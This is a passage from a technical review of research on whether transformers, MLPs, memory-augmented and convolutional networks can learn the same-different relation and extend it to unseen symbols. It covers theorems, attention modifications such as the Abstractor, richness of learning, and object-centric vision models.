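| 100 | 50 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.4% |

These figures describe the guarantee and do not predict a transformer's actual accuracy. In the 2021 benchmark, where the inputs were pictures and the encoder was also trained, 15 characters were enough for 95% accuracy on same-different, even without TCN.

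Guan and Bradic also show that ρ is an incomplete measure. They built training sets with equally frequent symbols and the same number of collisions, but distributed the collisions differently. In one set, a few strings might share symbols with many others, while in another the overlaps are spread evenly. The networks generalised differently even though ρ was the same. Guan and Bradic's own guarantee is for classification, and it requires the collisions to change the network's scores by less than the margin by which it would otherwise answer correctly. The requirement that each template appear often enough is easy to meet. With two equally common templates and 100 examples, the chance of failing it is below 0.4% by their formula.

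The experiments of Boix-Adserà and colleagues are consistent with this, but they don't separate the number of symbols from the number of examples, because each training set had *n* examples drawn from an alphabet of *n* symbols. The experiments used a two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads per layer. On the program task, it began to generalise well only with a training set that Boix-Adserà and colleagues call very large for such a simple problem. Training just the final layer also worked, as the theorem predicts, but it took more examples and longer training than adjusting all the weights. With a badly chosen learning rate, the transformer could generalise poorly even when its training error was close to zero, so a single failed run is weak evidence against the architecture.

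More symbols do not help with every relational task. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that analogies became harder for a one-layer transformer to learn as the number of entities grew, and that the model needed a variety of relations. That task requires working out each entity's role from its relations to other entities, whereas the same-different task only requires comparing two symbols.

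Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026), in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, also found that the training tasks matter, but their study bears only indirectly on sameness because no task involved comparing two items. Their networks received one cue for which feature to judge, such as colour, and another for which finger to respond with. "Attention" in this study was a mechanism through which the cues controlled how the network processed the stimulus. After training on three combinations of cues, networks with and without attention scored about 24% on new combinations. After training on six, a plain MLP scored 49% and the attention networks scored between 66% and 95%. Comparisons that use a single small training set therefore call for caution, since they can miss an architectural advantage that appears only with more varied training tasks.

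### Adding the plain dot product

The proof suggested a way to make transformers need less data. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the items. A standard attention head calculates its scores as X W_K W_Qᵀ Xᵀ, where W_K and W_Q are the learned key and query maps. Boix-Adserà and colleagues add a multiple of the identity matrix I:

X (W_K W_Qᵀ + aI) Xᵀ = X W_K W_Qᵀ Xᵀ + a XXᵀ

The number *a* is learned separately for each head. XXᵀ contains the dot products between the embeddings at every pair of positions, and is the same similarity matrix that CoRelNet uses before its softmax. If the symbols' embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, XXᵀ has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol and a 0 everywhere else. Every entry is therefore 1 for AA, BB and CC, while only the diagonal entries are 1 for AB and CD.

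The added term also addresses the problem Kerg and colleagues found when they gave CoRelNet learned projections, because it always compares new symbols in the same way as old ones. A standard transformer could in principle learn this term through W_K and W_Q, but training would have to find many suitable weights at once instead of one.

The modified transformers needed about a tenth of the data on several template tasks, including the majority task, in which the network reports whether the first symbol of a string makes up most of the rest. In that experiment, Boix-Adserà and colleagues also added a second parameter per head, *b*, to the matrices that determine what the head passes on.

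They also trained the language model GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text with both parameters, which added 288 numbers to a model with 117 million. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset but only from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Some heads of the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 already had unusually large values on the diagonals of these matrices, which suggests that extensive training can produce something similar without the extra parameters.

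### Producing an unseen symbol

The second parameter, *b*, is for tasks in which the answer is itself a symbol. A network that answers "same" or "different" uses two labels it was trained to output, even if the items are new. But a network that has to repeat the symbol D has never learned to output D if D didn't appear in training.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which the network must copy a single input symbol. The network scores each possible answer by the dot product of its final vector with that answer's embedding. With only one input item, the attention weight is always 1, so copying depends entirely on the matrix W_V W_Oᵀ, which determines what the head passes on. Training on symbols A and B changes this matrix mostly in the directions of their embeddings. In a high-dimensional space, the random embedding of D, a symbol not seen in training, is nearly at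 right angles to both, so the changes hardly affect D's score.

As the number of embedding dimensions grows, the first steps of training provably stop reducing the error on copying an unseen symbol. Replacing W_V W_Oᵀ with W_V W_Oᵀ + bI solves this, because raising *b* passes on more of whichever embedding the head attends to, including a new one. The proof covers only the start of training and a network with a single attention layer, but experiments confirmed that larger embeddings made copying worse and that adding *b* helped.

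When a problem contains several unseen symbols, this change is not enough. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" and then replaced the letters with unseen symbols. They found that the embeddings of unseen symbols became nearly identical during training. Part of the cause is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights a little at every step. For simple gradient descent, they proved that one step multiplies the distance between the output weights of two unseen symbols by at most

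1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, *r* is the maximum length of the network's final vector, and *p* is the highest probability the network gives to either symbol on the training data. As the network learns that these symbols are never the answer, *p* approaches zero and the distance shrinks at every step. Symbols that do appear in training get individual corrections that keep them apart. In the experiments, which used a different optimiser, the collapse occurred even without weight decay.

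The networks used the same vectors for reading and producing symbols, so the collapse also affected the input. In a same-different task, even a network that compares embeddings perfectly would then classify two different unseen symbols as the same. The problem does not arise in the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, where the embeddings never change, or in the picture tasks, where a shared encoder calculates them. Lazić and colleagues restored generalisation by combining separate attention heads that copy input embeddings, more varied training symbols, and embeddings that are either fixed or reset to random values from time to time.

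### Passing on symbols instead of features

The Abstractor, the design of Altabaa and colleagues, changes what attention passes on. Where ordinary self-attention gives item *i* the sum Σⱼ Rᵢⱼvⱼ, relational cross-attention gives it

Aᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ sⱼ

where sⱼ is a "symbol", a learned vector that identifies item *j* without describing it. In the simplest version there is one symbol for each position. This amounts to deleting the features column from the table for A, A, B, B and A, B, so that only the position marks remain. It also closely resembles the ESBN's retrieval of a blend of keys, but the comparisons happen in parallel and there is no external memory.

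The Abstractor has several heads, so it can compare items in several respects at once. Its query and key maps can differ, which lets it represent relations that depend on order. In one experiment, Altabaa and colleagues gave 64 random vectors a hidden ranking and trained networks to judge which of two came first. The Abstractor learned the task, but CoRelNet could not, because its dot product is the same in both directions. A version of CoRelNet with separate maps for the two items did learn it.

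The sorting experiment by Altabaa and colleagues is the best test of whether passing on features is the problem. The networks received ten objects in random order, drawn from a set of 48, and had to output the sorted order. An ordinary transformer needed far more training data than the Abstractor, and so did a copy of the Abstractor that differed only in using standard cross-attention, which passes on features. The copy had the same layers and a similar number of parameters, so the advantage must come from separating relations from features.

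After first training on 3,000 sequences with a related ranking, the Abstractor learned the main task much faster, but the same training did not help the transformer. The test sequences contained the same 48 objects as the training sequences, so the experiment shows that the separation helps a network learn a relation from less data, but not that it helps the network apply the relation to new objects.

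The Abstractor's symbols can't carry the features that many tasks also need. The Dual Attention Transformer, which Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, introduced, therefore has two kinds of heads side by side. Some are ordinary self-attention heads. In the others, item *i* receives

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (r(xᵢ, xⱼ) W_r + sⱼ W_s)

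The weights αᵢⱼ determine which items the head selects. The vector r(xᵢ, xⱼ) contains the results of several comparisons, each a dot product with its own learned maps, and the symbol sⱼ identifies the item xᵢ was compared with. The matrices W_r and W_s bring r(xᵢ, xⱼ) and sⱼ to the same size. A standard head uses one dot product both to select an item and to measure its similarity, whereas this head calculates the two separately. It can therefore select an item because of its position, and its output can still show that the item doesn't match.

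On Relational Games, Altabaa and Lafferty varied the training set from 250 to 2,500 images for four tasks and from 5,000 to 25,000 for the row-matching task. The new model needed less data than standard transformers, including one with larger layers, and the difference was greatest on row matching. A version with only relational heads did slightly better than one that also had ordinary heads, so the ordinary heads did little harm even where features were irrelevant. CoRelNet did slightly better than both. The models also learned faster when both sides of each comparison had to use the same map, which again suggests that a comparison close to the plain dot product helps.

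### Comparing groups of items

For row matching, a network has to compare relations with each other. The relational convolutions that Altabaa and Lafferty introduced in their work on hierarchical relations do this in stages. The network first calculates a table R[i, j, k], which holds comparison *k* between items *i* and *j*. It then applies a filter *f*, a learned template for the relations within a small group *g*:

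⟨R[g], f⟩ = Σᵢ,ⱼ Σₖ R[i, j, k] f[i, j, k]

where *i* and *j* range over the items in the group. Suppose there is one comparison, which equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A filter with +1 for the first and third items, −1 for the first and second, and −1 for the second and third gives ABA a score of 1. It gives AAB, ABB and AAA −1, and ABC 0. With several filters, each group gets a list of scores that describes its pattern. A second stage can compare these lists in the same way as the first stage compared items.

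In this network, attention instead chooses the groups. In one network trained to match rows, one learned group contained the top row and another the bottom row, and attention left out the irrelevant middle row. This worked only when training penalized attention that spread over many items.

After training on pentominoes, the relational convolution network scored 87% on row matching with striped shapes, while CoRelNet, PrediNet and the transformer scored below 65%. None of these models used TCN. On the *Set* task, the relational convolution network reached 98%. Altabaa and Lafferty ran 1,600 trials to find good settings for its competitors, and the best competitor reached 67.5%, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. But the network differs from a transformer in its comparisons, its filters and its grouping, and the result doesn't show which of these differences accounts for the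 transformer's lower score.

### Whether attention has to change

Transformers with standard attention can learn the same-different task if the training symbols are varied enough. The theorem establishes this for a network that trains only its final layer, and the experiments show that transformers that train all their weights need fewer examples. The modifications are therefore not generally required to learn sameness or extend it to new items. They help when data are scarce, and the sorting experiment provides good evidence that they help by keeping relations separate from features. None of these studies can show that attention itself is necessary, because nearly all their successful networks use some form of it.

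The two main changes also address different weaknesses. Adding *a*XXᵀ helps a transformer compare new items more reliably but still passes on the items' features. The Abstractor removes those features but normally relies on a learned comparison, which may fail for unseen items. A network trained on very few symbols could therefore benefit from both changes.

The gains are smaller outside purely relational tasks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the Dual Attention Transformer classified 89.7% correctly, compared with 86.4% for a standard transformer with more parameters. When expanding polynomials, the four-layer Dual Attention Transformer got 91.4% of the characters right, compared with 89.2% for a four-layer standard transformer, which again had more parameters.

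The evidence from language is mixed. Altabaa and Lafferty found that combining ordinary heads with the Abstractor's simpler relational heads did no better than a standard transformer. By contrast, Brasoveanu and colleagues found that the simpler heads did as well as the full version on their grammar test after training on 10 million words. With 100 million words, the full version was ahead on six of seven benchmarks in a matched pair of models, but in another comparison the full version's training broke down while the simpler version trained normally.

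## Networks with neither attention nor memory

The simplest network for the same-different task is an MLP that receives the embeddings of both items as one long list of numbers. It has no memory, no attention and no built-in comparison such as the dot product. Since the 1990s, critics have argued that such a network cannot apply "same" to items that were not in its training data. This is provably true for one way of coding the items. With other codings, MLPs learn the relation, and under the right training conditions they need to train on only a handful of items.

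### Weights that training never reaches

The argument comes from Gary Marcus, whose experiment with infants is the source of the identity rules task. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues restate it in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) and accept it for one-hot inputs, where each symbol has its own input unit, which is 1 for that symbol and 0 for all others.

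Sinha and colleagues also pointed out that an unseen symbol's unit is always 0 during training, so the weights from that unit keep their random starting values. When the symbol appears in a test, its effect on the network is random.

A code with one unit per property has a milder form of the same weakness. A network trained on red squares and blue circles could handle a blue square, because training has adjusted the weights for both "blue" and "square". It could not handle a triangle if "triangle" had its own unit, because training would not have adjusted that unit's weights. A single unit that codes height as a number is less affected, because it is active for every height.

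Marcus concluded that networks need built-in symbolic operations. Geiger and colleagues conclude that they need a different input code.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues, who proved that a simplified transformer can learn template tasks, also turned the objection to MLPs into a theorem. It has the following premises:

- The input consists of the one-hot codes of all the symbols in the string, joined end to end. Each symbol therefore has a separate input unit for every position.
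- The starting weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution.
- Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example. The result also holds for small batches of examples and for Adam, a common variant.
- The templates contain only wildcards, and they don't all have the same label.
- There are at least as many unseen symbols as positions in the string.

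Under these conditions, however long training lasts, the expected squared error on some string of unseen symbols is at least a constant *c* > 0. This constant depends only on the task, so more data can't reduce it.

The proof uses a symmetry. Suppose C and D are unseen. Exchanging their input units in only the second position turns CC into CD but changes no training example, because both units are always 0 in training. The starting weights of the two units come from the same distribution, so a run with those weights exchanged is just as likely. The network's average output over all possible runs must therefore be the same for CC and CD.

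If the correct labels are +1 for CC and −1 for CD, and the shared average output is μ, the expected squared error is at least (μ − 1)² for CC and (μ + 1)² for CD. At least one of these bounds is 1 or more. A network that always output 0 would have an error of 1 on both.

The theorem concerns the weights that training finds. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that weights that solve the task do exist, because a large enough MLP can approximate any function. The theorem also doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the transformer in their positive result first converts each symbol into an embedding, using the same matrix at every position, while the MLP receives the raw codes.

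### Equality between random vectors

Geiger and colleagues instead gave each item a vector of ten random numbers. Almost none of these numbers is exactly zero, so training adjusts all the weights, and new items use the same weights as old ones. The network was an MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units. It trained on a stream of pairs, half of them identical, and never received the same pair twice. The test pairs contained only new vectors. Accuracy rose above chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after more than 1,000 examples. These results are averages over 20 runs with the best of the many settings tried.

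Weights that solve this task are easy to write down. Each hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. For each dimension, one unit can take *a* − *b* as its weighted sum and another can take *b* − *a*, so their outputs add up to the absolute difference |*a* − *b*|. Adding these differences over all dimensions gives 0 for two copies of A = (2, 0), and 4 for A and B = (0, 2). The network can answer "same" whenever the total is below a threshold.

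Any two vectors that differ by less than the threshold also count as the same. Geiger and colleagues prove that no choice of weights avoids this completely, unless exact ties between the two outputs count as "same". The outputs change gradually with the input, so a network that labels A and A "same" must also give that label to A and a vector extremely close to A. This applies to any network with continuous outputs, including the ESBN and the transformer as well as MLPs.

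Geiger and colleagues also tested hierarchical equality, a task close to RMTS. The network receives two pairs and must answer "yes" if both are "same" or both are "different". An MLP with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples. One with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000, or more than 10,000 if the vectors had first been trained on simple yes-or-no properties.

Reusing a network that had already learned simple equality was far more efficient. Geiger and colleagues applied its hidden layer to each pair, then to the two resulting vectors. This network scored above chance before any training on the hierarchical task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 further examples. The method follows Premack's route of labelling each pair and then comparing the labels, but it uses hidden units instead of memory registers. The researchers arranged the three steps by hand, however, so the network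 did not have to learn that the task has two levels.

Problems in which both pairs were "different" remained the hardest for this network. In the hand-written solution, every "same" pair leaves all the hidden units at zero, but each "different" pair leaves its own pattern of differences. Two such patterns are usually unlike each other, so a network that compares them will tend to answer "no", which may explain the difficulty.

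Marcus's criticism also covered recurrent networks that learn sequences. Geiger and colleagues trained an LSTM, which has memory in its hidden state, to produce ABA sequences. Its 380 training sequences were built from 20 items, and all of them followed the pattern. At each step the network output a vector, and the item with the nearest vector counted as its answer. This allowed it to produce items not in its training data. It succeeded, but only after tens of thousands of presentations.

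### A counterexample with one-hot symbols

The theorem covers only one-hot codes, so it doesn't apply to random vectors. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, challenged it more directly by keeping the one-hot symbols but passing each one through a randomly initialized embedding matrix before the MLP. The MLP had four hidden layers of 256 units. It trained on half the symbols, in 10,000 batches of 128 examples, and was tested on the other half.

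Accuracy on unseen symbols was well above chance with more than about 500 symbols in total, and almost perfect with more than about 4,000, half of which were used for training.

This network violates only the first premise, that the one-hot codes go directly into the MLP, but that is enough to break the symmetry argument. The same matrix embeds the symbols in both positions, so exchanging C and D affects both at once. CC becomes DD and CD becomes DC, and the correct answers don't change. The proof requires an exchange that turns a "same" pair into a "different" one, and none is available here.

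The theorem is therefore correct about the networks it describes, but it doesn't support the general claim that MLPs cannot learn relations. Once both architectures have an embedding matrix, the remaining difference is how much data they need. However, two thousand training symbols is far more than the five characters in the hardest condition of most of the 2021 tasks.

Tong and Pehlevan also give general conditions under which any network handles new inputs. Both the network and the correct rule must be smooth, the network must fit its training data, and every new input must be close to a training input. These conditions explain little about sameness. Exact sameness is not a smooth rule, since the slightest change to one of two identical vectors makes them different. Also, in the worst case, the number of training examples needed to have one near every possible input grows exponentially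 with the number of dimensions.

### How training decides what the network learns

A better explanation came a year later. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, show that the same MLP may need either a few symbols or a great many, depending on how much its hidden units change during training. They call this the richness of learning. Their network has one hidden layer:

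f(x) = (1/(γ√d)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

The input x is the list of both items' vectors, each with *d* numbers, and φ sets negative values to zero. A positive output means "same". γ controls the richness. If γ is close to zero, the division makes the output so sensitive that tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data. The hidden units then stay almost as they were at the random start, which researchers call the lazy regime. If γ is 1, the network is in the rich regime, where the weights have to move much further and the hidden units come to respond to whatever matters for the task.

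Each hidden unit has one set of weights for the first item and another for the second. In the rich regime, the two sets become equal in units that favour "same" and opposite in units that favour "different". Four such units can already do the comparison. If z₁ and z₂ are the two items and v is any fixed direction, they compute

f = |v · z₁ + v · z₂| − ρ|v · z₁ − v · z₂|

The second term is zero when the items are identical, so the output is positive. When they differ, a large ρ usually makes the second term outweigh the first, making the output negative. In the toy example with v = (1, 0), the pair A, A gives 4 and the pair A, B gives 2 − 2ρ, which is negative when ρ is above 1.

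One direction isn't always enough. With v = (1, 1), both A and B give 2, so the network classifies them as the same. For random vectors, Tong and Pehlevan calculate that four units classify a "different" pair correctly with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1, 94% for ρ = 10 and 99.4% for ρ = 100. A network with more units can combine several directions.

The learned subtraction also works for new items because a new random vector almost always overlaps somewhat with v. One-hot codes lack this overlap, since training would leave v unchanged at the input units of unseen symbols, as Marcus objected.

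Tong and Pehlevan prove that equal and opposite weights are the best solution in a simplified network, in the sense of separating the two classes as widely as possible, when the training data are unlimited. For the actual network they derive an approximate formula. With *L* training symbols, where *L* is at least 3, the accuracy on new symbols is about

½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L)/(13(π − 2))))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table gives the resulting values, with their separate estimate of 75% for two symbols.

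| Training symbols | Predicted accuracy on new symbols |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.99% |

The formula does not contain *d*, so the length of the vectors should make no difference. Simulations matched both predictions closely. An MLP with no attention, memory or normalization across items can therefore learn "same" from about as few symbols as the networks in the 2021 comparison had. Its task was easier in one respect, because it received random vectors, while those networks also had to learn to encode pictures.

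A lazy network cannot develop the opposite weights, but it can use a cruder statistical difference. The sum of all the numbers in a pair has twice the variance when the two vectors are identical, because they can't partly cancel each other. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the error of a very wide lazy network shrinks at least as fast as exp(−L/d²), up to a constant factor, where L is the number of symbols and d is the length of each vector. In the worst case, vectors ten times as long would require a hundred times as many symbols.

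A lazy network thus learns the rule slowly, and doesn't merely memorise the training symbols. Tong and Pehlevan also tested this with noise, so that two copies of a symbol were never exactly alike. Given enough training symbols, the rich network approached the best accuracy possible for a solver designed for new symbols. Lazier networks did worse, but with a lot of noise they tended to beat an ideal solver designed only for symbols from the training set.

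These results make it risky to blame an architecture for a failure on a same-different task. The rich and lazy networks had the same units, were trained on the same kind of data, and differed only in γ and the learning rate that goes with it. Few of the comparisons between architectures report how rich the learning was.

### Matching and finding the odd one out

Tong and Pehlevan (2024) compared MLPs with transformers on three tasks from psychology, using the same amount of computation to train each network. The items were points in a plane. They also included a network with a relational bottleneck. This network receives only dot products between the points and, in its basic form, processes them with a single layer.

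In the match-to-sample task, five points lie evenly spaced on a circle and the network must report which of them is closest to a sixth. The circle's rotation changes from problem to problem, so no fixed location is always the right answer. In the sphere oddball task, six points cluster around a random centre, and one of them is displaced 5 units in a random direction. In the line oddball task, the points lie along a random line through the origin, and one is displaced sideways from it. The network must identify the displaced point. In the line task, this isn't always the point furthest from the others, because a point on the line may lie further out.

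With the same amount of computation, the MLP reached a lower loss (the measure of error that training reduces) than the transformer on all three tasks. The difference was large on the first two and small on the line task. The MLP also did better when the test problems differed from those in training. It still matched points correctly on larger and smaller circles, and it found oddballs that had moved further than any in training. The transformer's performance fell in both cases.

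The oddball result may be due to the transformer's normalization rather than its attention. As the odd point moved further away, the MLP's score for it kept rising, while the transformer's levelled off. The transformer normalizes every vector to a standard size just before its output layer, which caps its scores.

During training, the five points on the circle always came in clockwise order. When Tong and Pehlevan scrambled them, every network did poorly. The bottleneck network's poor performance is surprising at first, because that network only had to pick the largest of five dot products.

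One explanation is that the training points are evenly spaced and in order, so their dot products with the sixth point always trace a cosine wave. These five dot products can vary in only two independent ways, and training never adjusts how the output layer treats the other three. Scrambling the points makes the dot products vary in those other ways. Marcus's argument about untrained weights thus also applies to a network that receives only relations, if the relations in its training data are too regular.

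The basic bottleneck network learned the first two tasks with the least computation but failed on the line task, where the answer is not a simple weighted sum of the dot products. It succeeded once Tong and Pehlevan added two more layers.

These tasks are only loosely related to the same-different task. The networks judged distance and alignment, and honeybees can do plain match-to-sample. The inputs had just two dimensions, and the networks received unlimited fresh examples. Tong and Pehlevan say this favours MLPs, and expect transformers to do better when data are limited. Long inputs can also be a problem for MLPs. On a separate task, which required inferring a linear rule from examples in the input, the plain MLP failed completely with more than 26 examples, while the transformer still learned.

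### When both items are in one image

In all the experiments so far, each item arrives separately, in a fixed place in the input. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) studied convolutional networks that receive one image with both items somewhere in it. They first trained nine such networks on each of the 23 SVRT problems, with a million training images per problem. The networks did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position, such as whether one shape is inside another. On some sameness problems, even the best network was close to chance. Deeper networks did considerably better on sameness, but depth made little difference on the position problems.

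The SVRT problems also differ in how their images look, which could explain part of this gap. Kim and colleagues therefore designed images that worked for both kinds of question. Each image contained two small square patterns of random black and white pixels. In one task, a network had to report whether the patterns were identical, and in the other, whether they were side by side or one above the other. The network trained on 20 million images with no repeats, and Kim and colleagues measured how quickly its accuracy rose during training. The experiment therefore tested whether the network could learn the relation at all, but it did not include a separate test on held-out patterns.

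Every run learned the position question almost immediately. On the sameness question, accuracy either stayed at chance for a while and then jumped, or never rose. When images were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the runs never learned sameness. Larger patterns didn't cause this problem, although they allow far more possible items. Larger networks reached higher accuracy when they learned, but they more often failed to learn.

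Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learn "subtraction templates", with positive weights for one region of the image and negative weights for another. Identical patterns in the two regions cancel out, whatever they look like. Tong and Pehlevan later found the same solution in rich MLPs. However, it needs a separate template for each arrangement of the two patterns. Two patterns four pixels wide can occupy about five million pairs of positions in an image 60 pixels wide, and about 490 million in an image 180 pixels wide.

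The relation network had the same problem. It compares pairs of image locations, and a location may contain part of an item, several items or only background. It never learned in the 180-pixel images. Kim and colleagues also trained it on an easier task, judging whether two objects were the same, with 12 possible objects (two shapes in six colours), one of which they left out of training. It reached about 90% on the training objects but stayed at chance on problems that included the left-out object, although the training objects included both its shape and its colour in other combinations.

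Learning became easy when Kim and colleagues separated the items for the network. They put each pattern in its own image, at its original position, and passed the two images through two copies of the same convolutional network. A few further layers then compared the outputs. This network learned to tell whether the patterns were the same within five million images for every image size.

Kim and colleagues argue that abstract visual reasoning needs some way to separate objects and work with their representations, presumably through feedback. They suggest that spatial attention, working memory and the grouping of features into objects may be the key components, and cite brain studies in support.

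The experiments support only part of this conclusion. They show that separating the objects removes the difficulty, but the researchers did the separating. No network in the study, including the one that succeeded, had attention or working memory, so the experiments could not show that a network needs one or the other.

Tong and Pehlevan (2025) later found that even a plain MLP can learn same and different from whole images under some conditions. They used a version of Kim and colleagues' random patterns and fed the pixels to the MLP as one long list. With rich learning, the network recognised sameness in new patterns after training on relatively few, and its accuracy stayed perfect as the images grew. Lazier networks needed more training patterns and did worse on larger images. But every pattern had to fit into one cell of a grid. A three-by-three grid has only 36 pairs of cells, so the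 network needed far fewer templates than it would with freely placed patterns.

The results were much the same with pentominoes that could appear in any rotation. An earlier study had found that an MLP stayed at chance on this task without a special training programme. The rich MLP needed no such programme, although its accuracy fell somewhat in larger images. But when the task was to judge whether two photographs showed the same class of object, the richest network did worst, perhaps because it overfitted the limited training data.

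### Learning to learn the relation

Changing the training method can also help convolutional networks. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two, four and six convolutional layers, using the designs of Kim and colleagues. The networks had to judge in every case whether two shapes were the same. The training used ten kinds of images, including the original SVRT outlines, arrows, irregular polygons and pairs of lines.

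Ordinary training looks for one set of weights with a low total error over all ten kinds. Gupta and colleagues compared it with meta-learning, which looks for a good starting point from which the network can adapt quickly to each kind. If θ stands for the starting weights and Lₜ for the error on kind *t*, their method, called MAML, minimises

Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

The expression in brackets is the set of weights after one training step of size α on images of that kind. In each episode, the network adjusts its weights on 4 to 10 labelled images of one kind and then classifies three more. The error on those three determines how the starting weights change. This favors starting weights that capture what all the kinds have in common, which here is the relation between the shapes.

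Ordinary training and meta-learning used the same images, about 100,000 in total. With ordinary training, all three networks stayed close to chance on most kinds of images, even those in the training data. With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten kinds, while the two-layer network was still at chance on most.

Gupta and colleagues then trained the six-layer network on nine of the ten kinds of image and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. Accuracy was about 95% or higher on seven kinds and lower on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. It was lowest on lines, but still above chance. The network had the same architecture as before, so the earlier failures did not show that this design lacked a component necessary for learning the relation.

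It is less clear how well the network extends the relation to new kinds of image. The test appears to follow the same episode format. If so, the network could adjust its weights on a few labelled images of the new kind before answering. The test would then measure fast learning from a few examples, which is easier than applying an already learned rule to unfamiliar images without further training.

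Gupta and colleagues describe the training algorithm as the only difference between meta-learning and ordinary training, but the learning rates also differed. Ordinary training used a rate of 0.001, while the outer loop of the meta-learning used 0.0001, the rate Kim and colleagues had chosen for these networks. Ordinary training might have done better with the lower rate or with more images, since Kim and colleagues used a million for each SVRT problem.

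## Images in which objects must first be found

The ESBN's perfect scores on the same-different task depend on each shape being centred in its own image. Puebla and Bowers trained ten ESBNs on pairs of SVRT outlines, each in its own image. When the outlines were centred, the networks learned the task in fewer than 20 passes through the training data and then generalised perfectly to other kinds of shape. They could not learn the task at all when the outlines were at random positions.

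Puebla and Bowers also measured how much training on the centred outlines changed the weights. The encoder's weights stayed at their random initial values, and only the controller learned. They then gave these networks pairs of random-noise images, in which the second was a copy of the first with between 0 and 1,000 pixels inverted. The estimated probability of "same" was almost 1 for exact copies and almost 0 when one or more pixels differed.

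### Identical objects or identical images

Puebla and Bowers conclude that the ESBN detects whether two whole images are identical, pixel for pixel, rather than learning an abstract relation. This shortcut gives the right answer whenever every copy of a shape appears in the same place, as in the original benchmark.

The translation test supports this criticism better than the pixel test does. Training rewarded the networks for ignoring position, yet they still failed on the shifted outlines. In the pixel test, the two images are different, if only by one pixel, and nothing in the training rewarded the networks for ignoring small differences.

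TCN may explain both results. Puebla and Bowers do not mention it, but their networks probably used it, because in the original experiments the ESBN never learned the same-different task without it. With two images, TCN turns even small differences between embeddings into values of plus and minus one, so an inverted pixel can have much the same effect as a new shape. A star and a shifted copy of it get about the same score as a star and a moon, so the controller has nothing to learn from. The encoder also gets hardly any error signal, because moving two embeddings slightly closer together barely changes these values. If this is right, the failure comes from combining the ESBN with this normalization.

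Networks without external memory also have this weakness. In *GAMR*, Vaishnav and Serre (2022) shifted the characters of the original benchmark by up to five pixels. A transformer, a relation network and the ESBN had all been almost perfect on centred characters, but dropped to about 50% on same-different and RMTS, even with no characters held out. Random noise in the images also reduced the ESBN to chance.

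Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, replied that the ESBN and CoRelNet assume the objects in their input have already been separated. Puebla and Bowers answer that the ESBN failed on their shifted outlines even though each image contained only one. They are right that separation is not enough, since the ESBN also needs an object's embedding to stay the same when the object moves. But Webb and colleagues had already listed sensitivity to shifts and noise as a weakness, along with the lack of a way to find objects. Their new model, OCRAbs, addresses both.

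### Selecting objects one after another

Spatial attention can supply the objects in two main ways: by selecting them in sequence or by dividing up the whole image at once. GAMR, the Guided Attention Model for (visual) Reasoning that Vaishnav and Serre introduced, works in sequence. Like the ESBN, it has an LSTM controller and an external memory. It processes an image as follows:

1. A convolutional encoder turns the image into a grid of 64 locations, with 128 numbers for each, and normalizes these features within the image.
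2. The controller produces a query, which guides the next shift of attention, as well as a gate and an output vector.
3. The attention step adds the query to the features at every location, normalizes the result, and uses it to weight the features. Summing over the locations gives one context vector zₜ, which should describe the selected part of the image.
4. The network adds up the rows already in its memory bank and multiplies the sum by the gate. This is the controller's next input. The context vector then becomes a new row.
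5. After four steps, a small MLP *r* processes every pair of rows, and the network adds up the results: Σᵢ,ⱼ r(zᵢ, zⱼ). A final layer combines this sum with the controller's last output and produces the answer.

The last step is a relation network that receives four selected vectors, so it processes 16 pairs instead of the 4,096 that all 64 locations would make. GAMR has no relational bottleneck, because the features of the selected regions reach both the controller and the MLP. Its memory also does less than the ESBN's, since it keeps the context vectors until the end but does not compare them or look up individual ones.

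After training on 1,000 images per problem, GAMR averaged 82% on the SVRT problems about sameness. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, got 57%, and a ResNet with added self-attention got 69%. On the problems about spatial relations, all three scored about 95% or more.

Vaishnav and Serre also tested whether GAMR could apply what it had learned to a related problem without further training. They trained it on problem 21, in which one shape may be a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. It scored 91% on problem 15, where the question is whether four shapes arranged in a square are identical, while ResNet-50 scored at chance. Such transfer does not always mean the network has learned the full rule. Problem 5 requires finding two pairs of identical shapes, but maps of the image regions that influenced GAMR's answers suggested that it looked for only one pair.

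These transfer tests all used the same style of outline. GAMR did worse when the images themselves changed. Enlarging them to one and a half times their original size lowered its accuracy on problem 1, the plain same-different problem, from 97% to 75%.

### Dividing the image into slots

OCRAbs instead finds all the objects in parallel through slot attention, a method from 2020. It starts with a set of slots, which are vectors with random starting values. Each slot *k* computes a query qₖ, and each image location *n* has a key kₙ and a value vₙ. The share of location *n* that goes to slot *k* is

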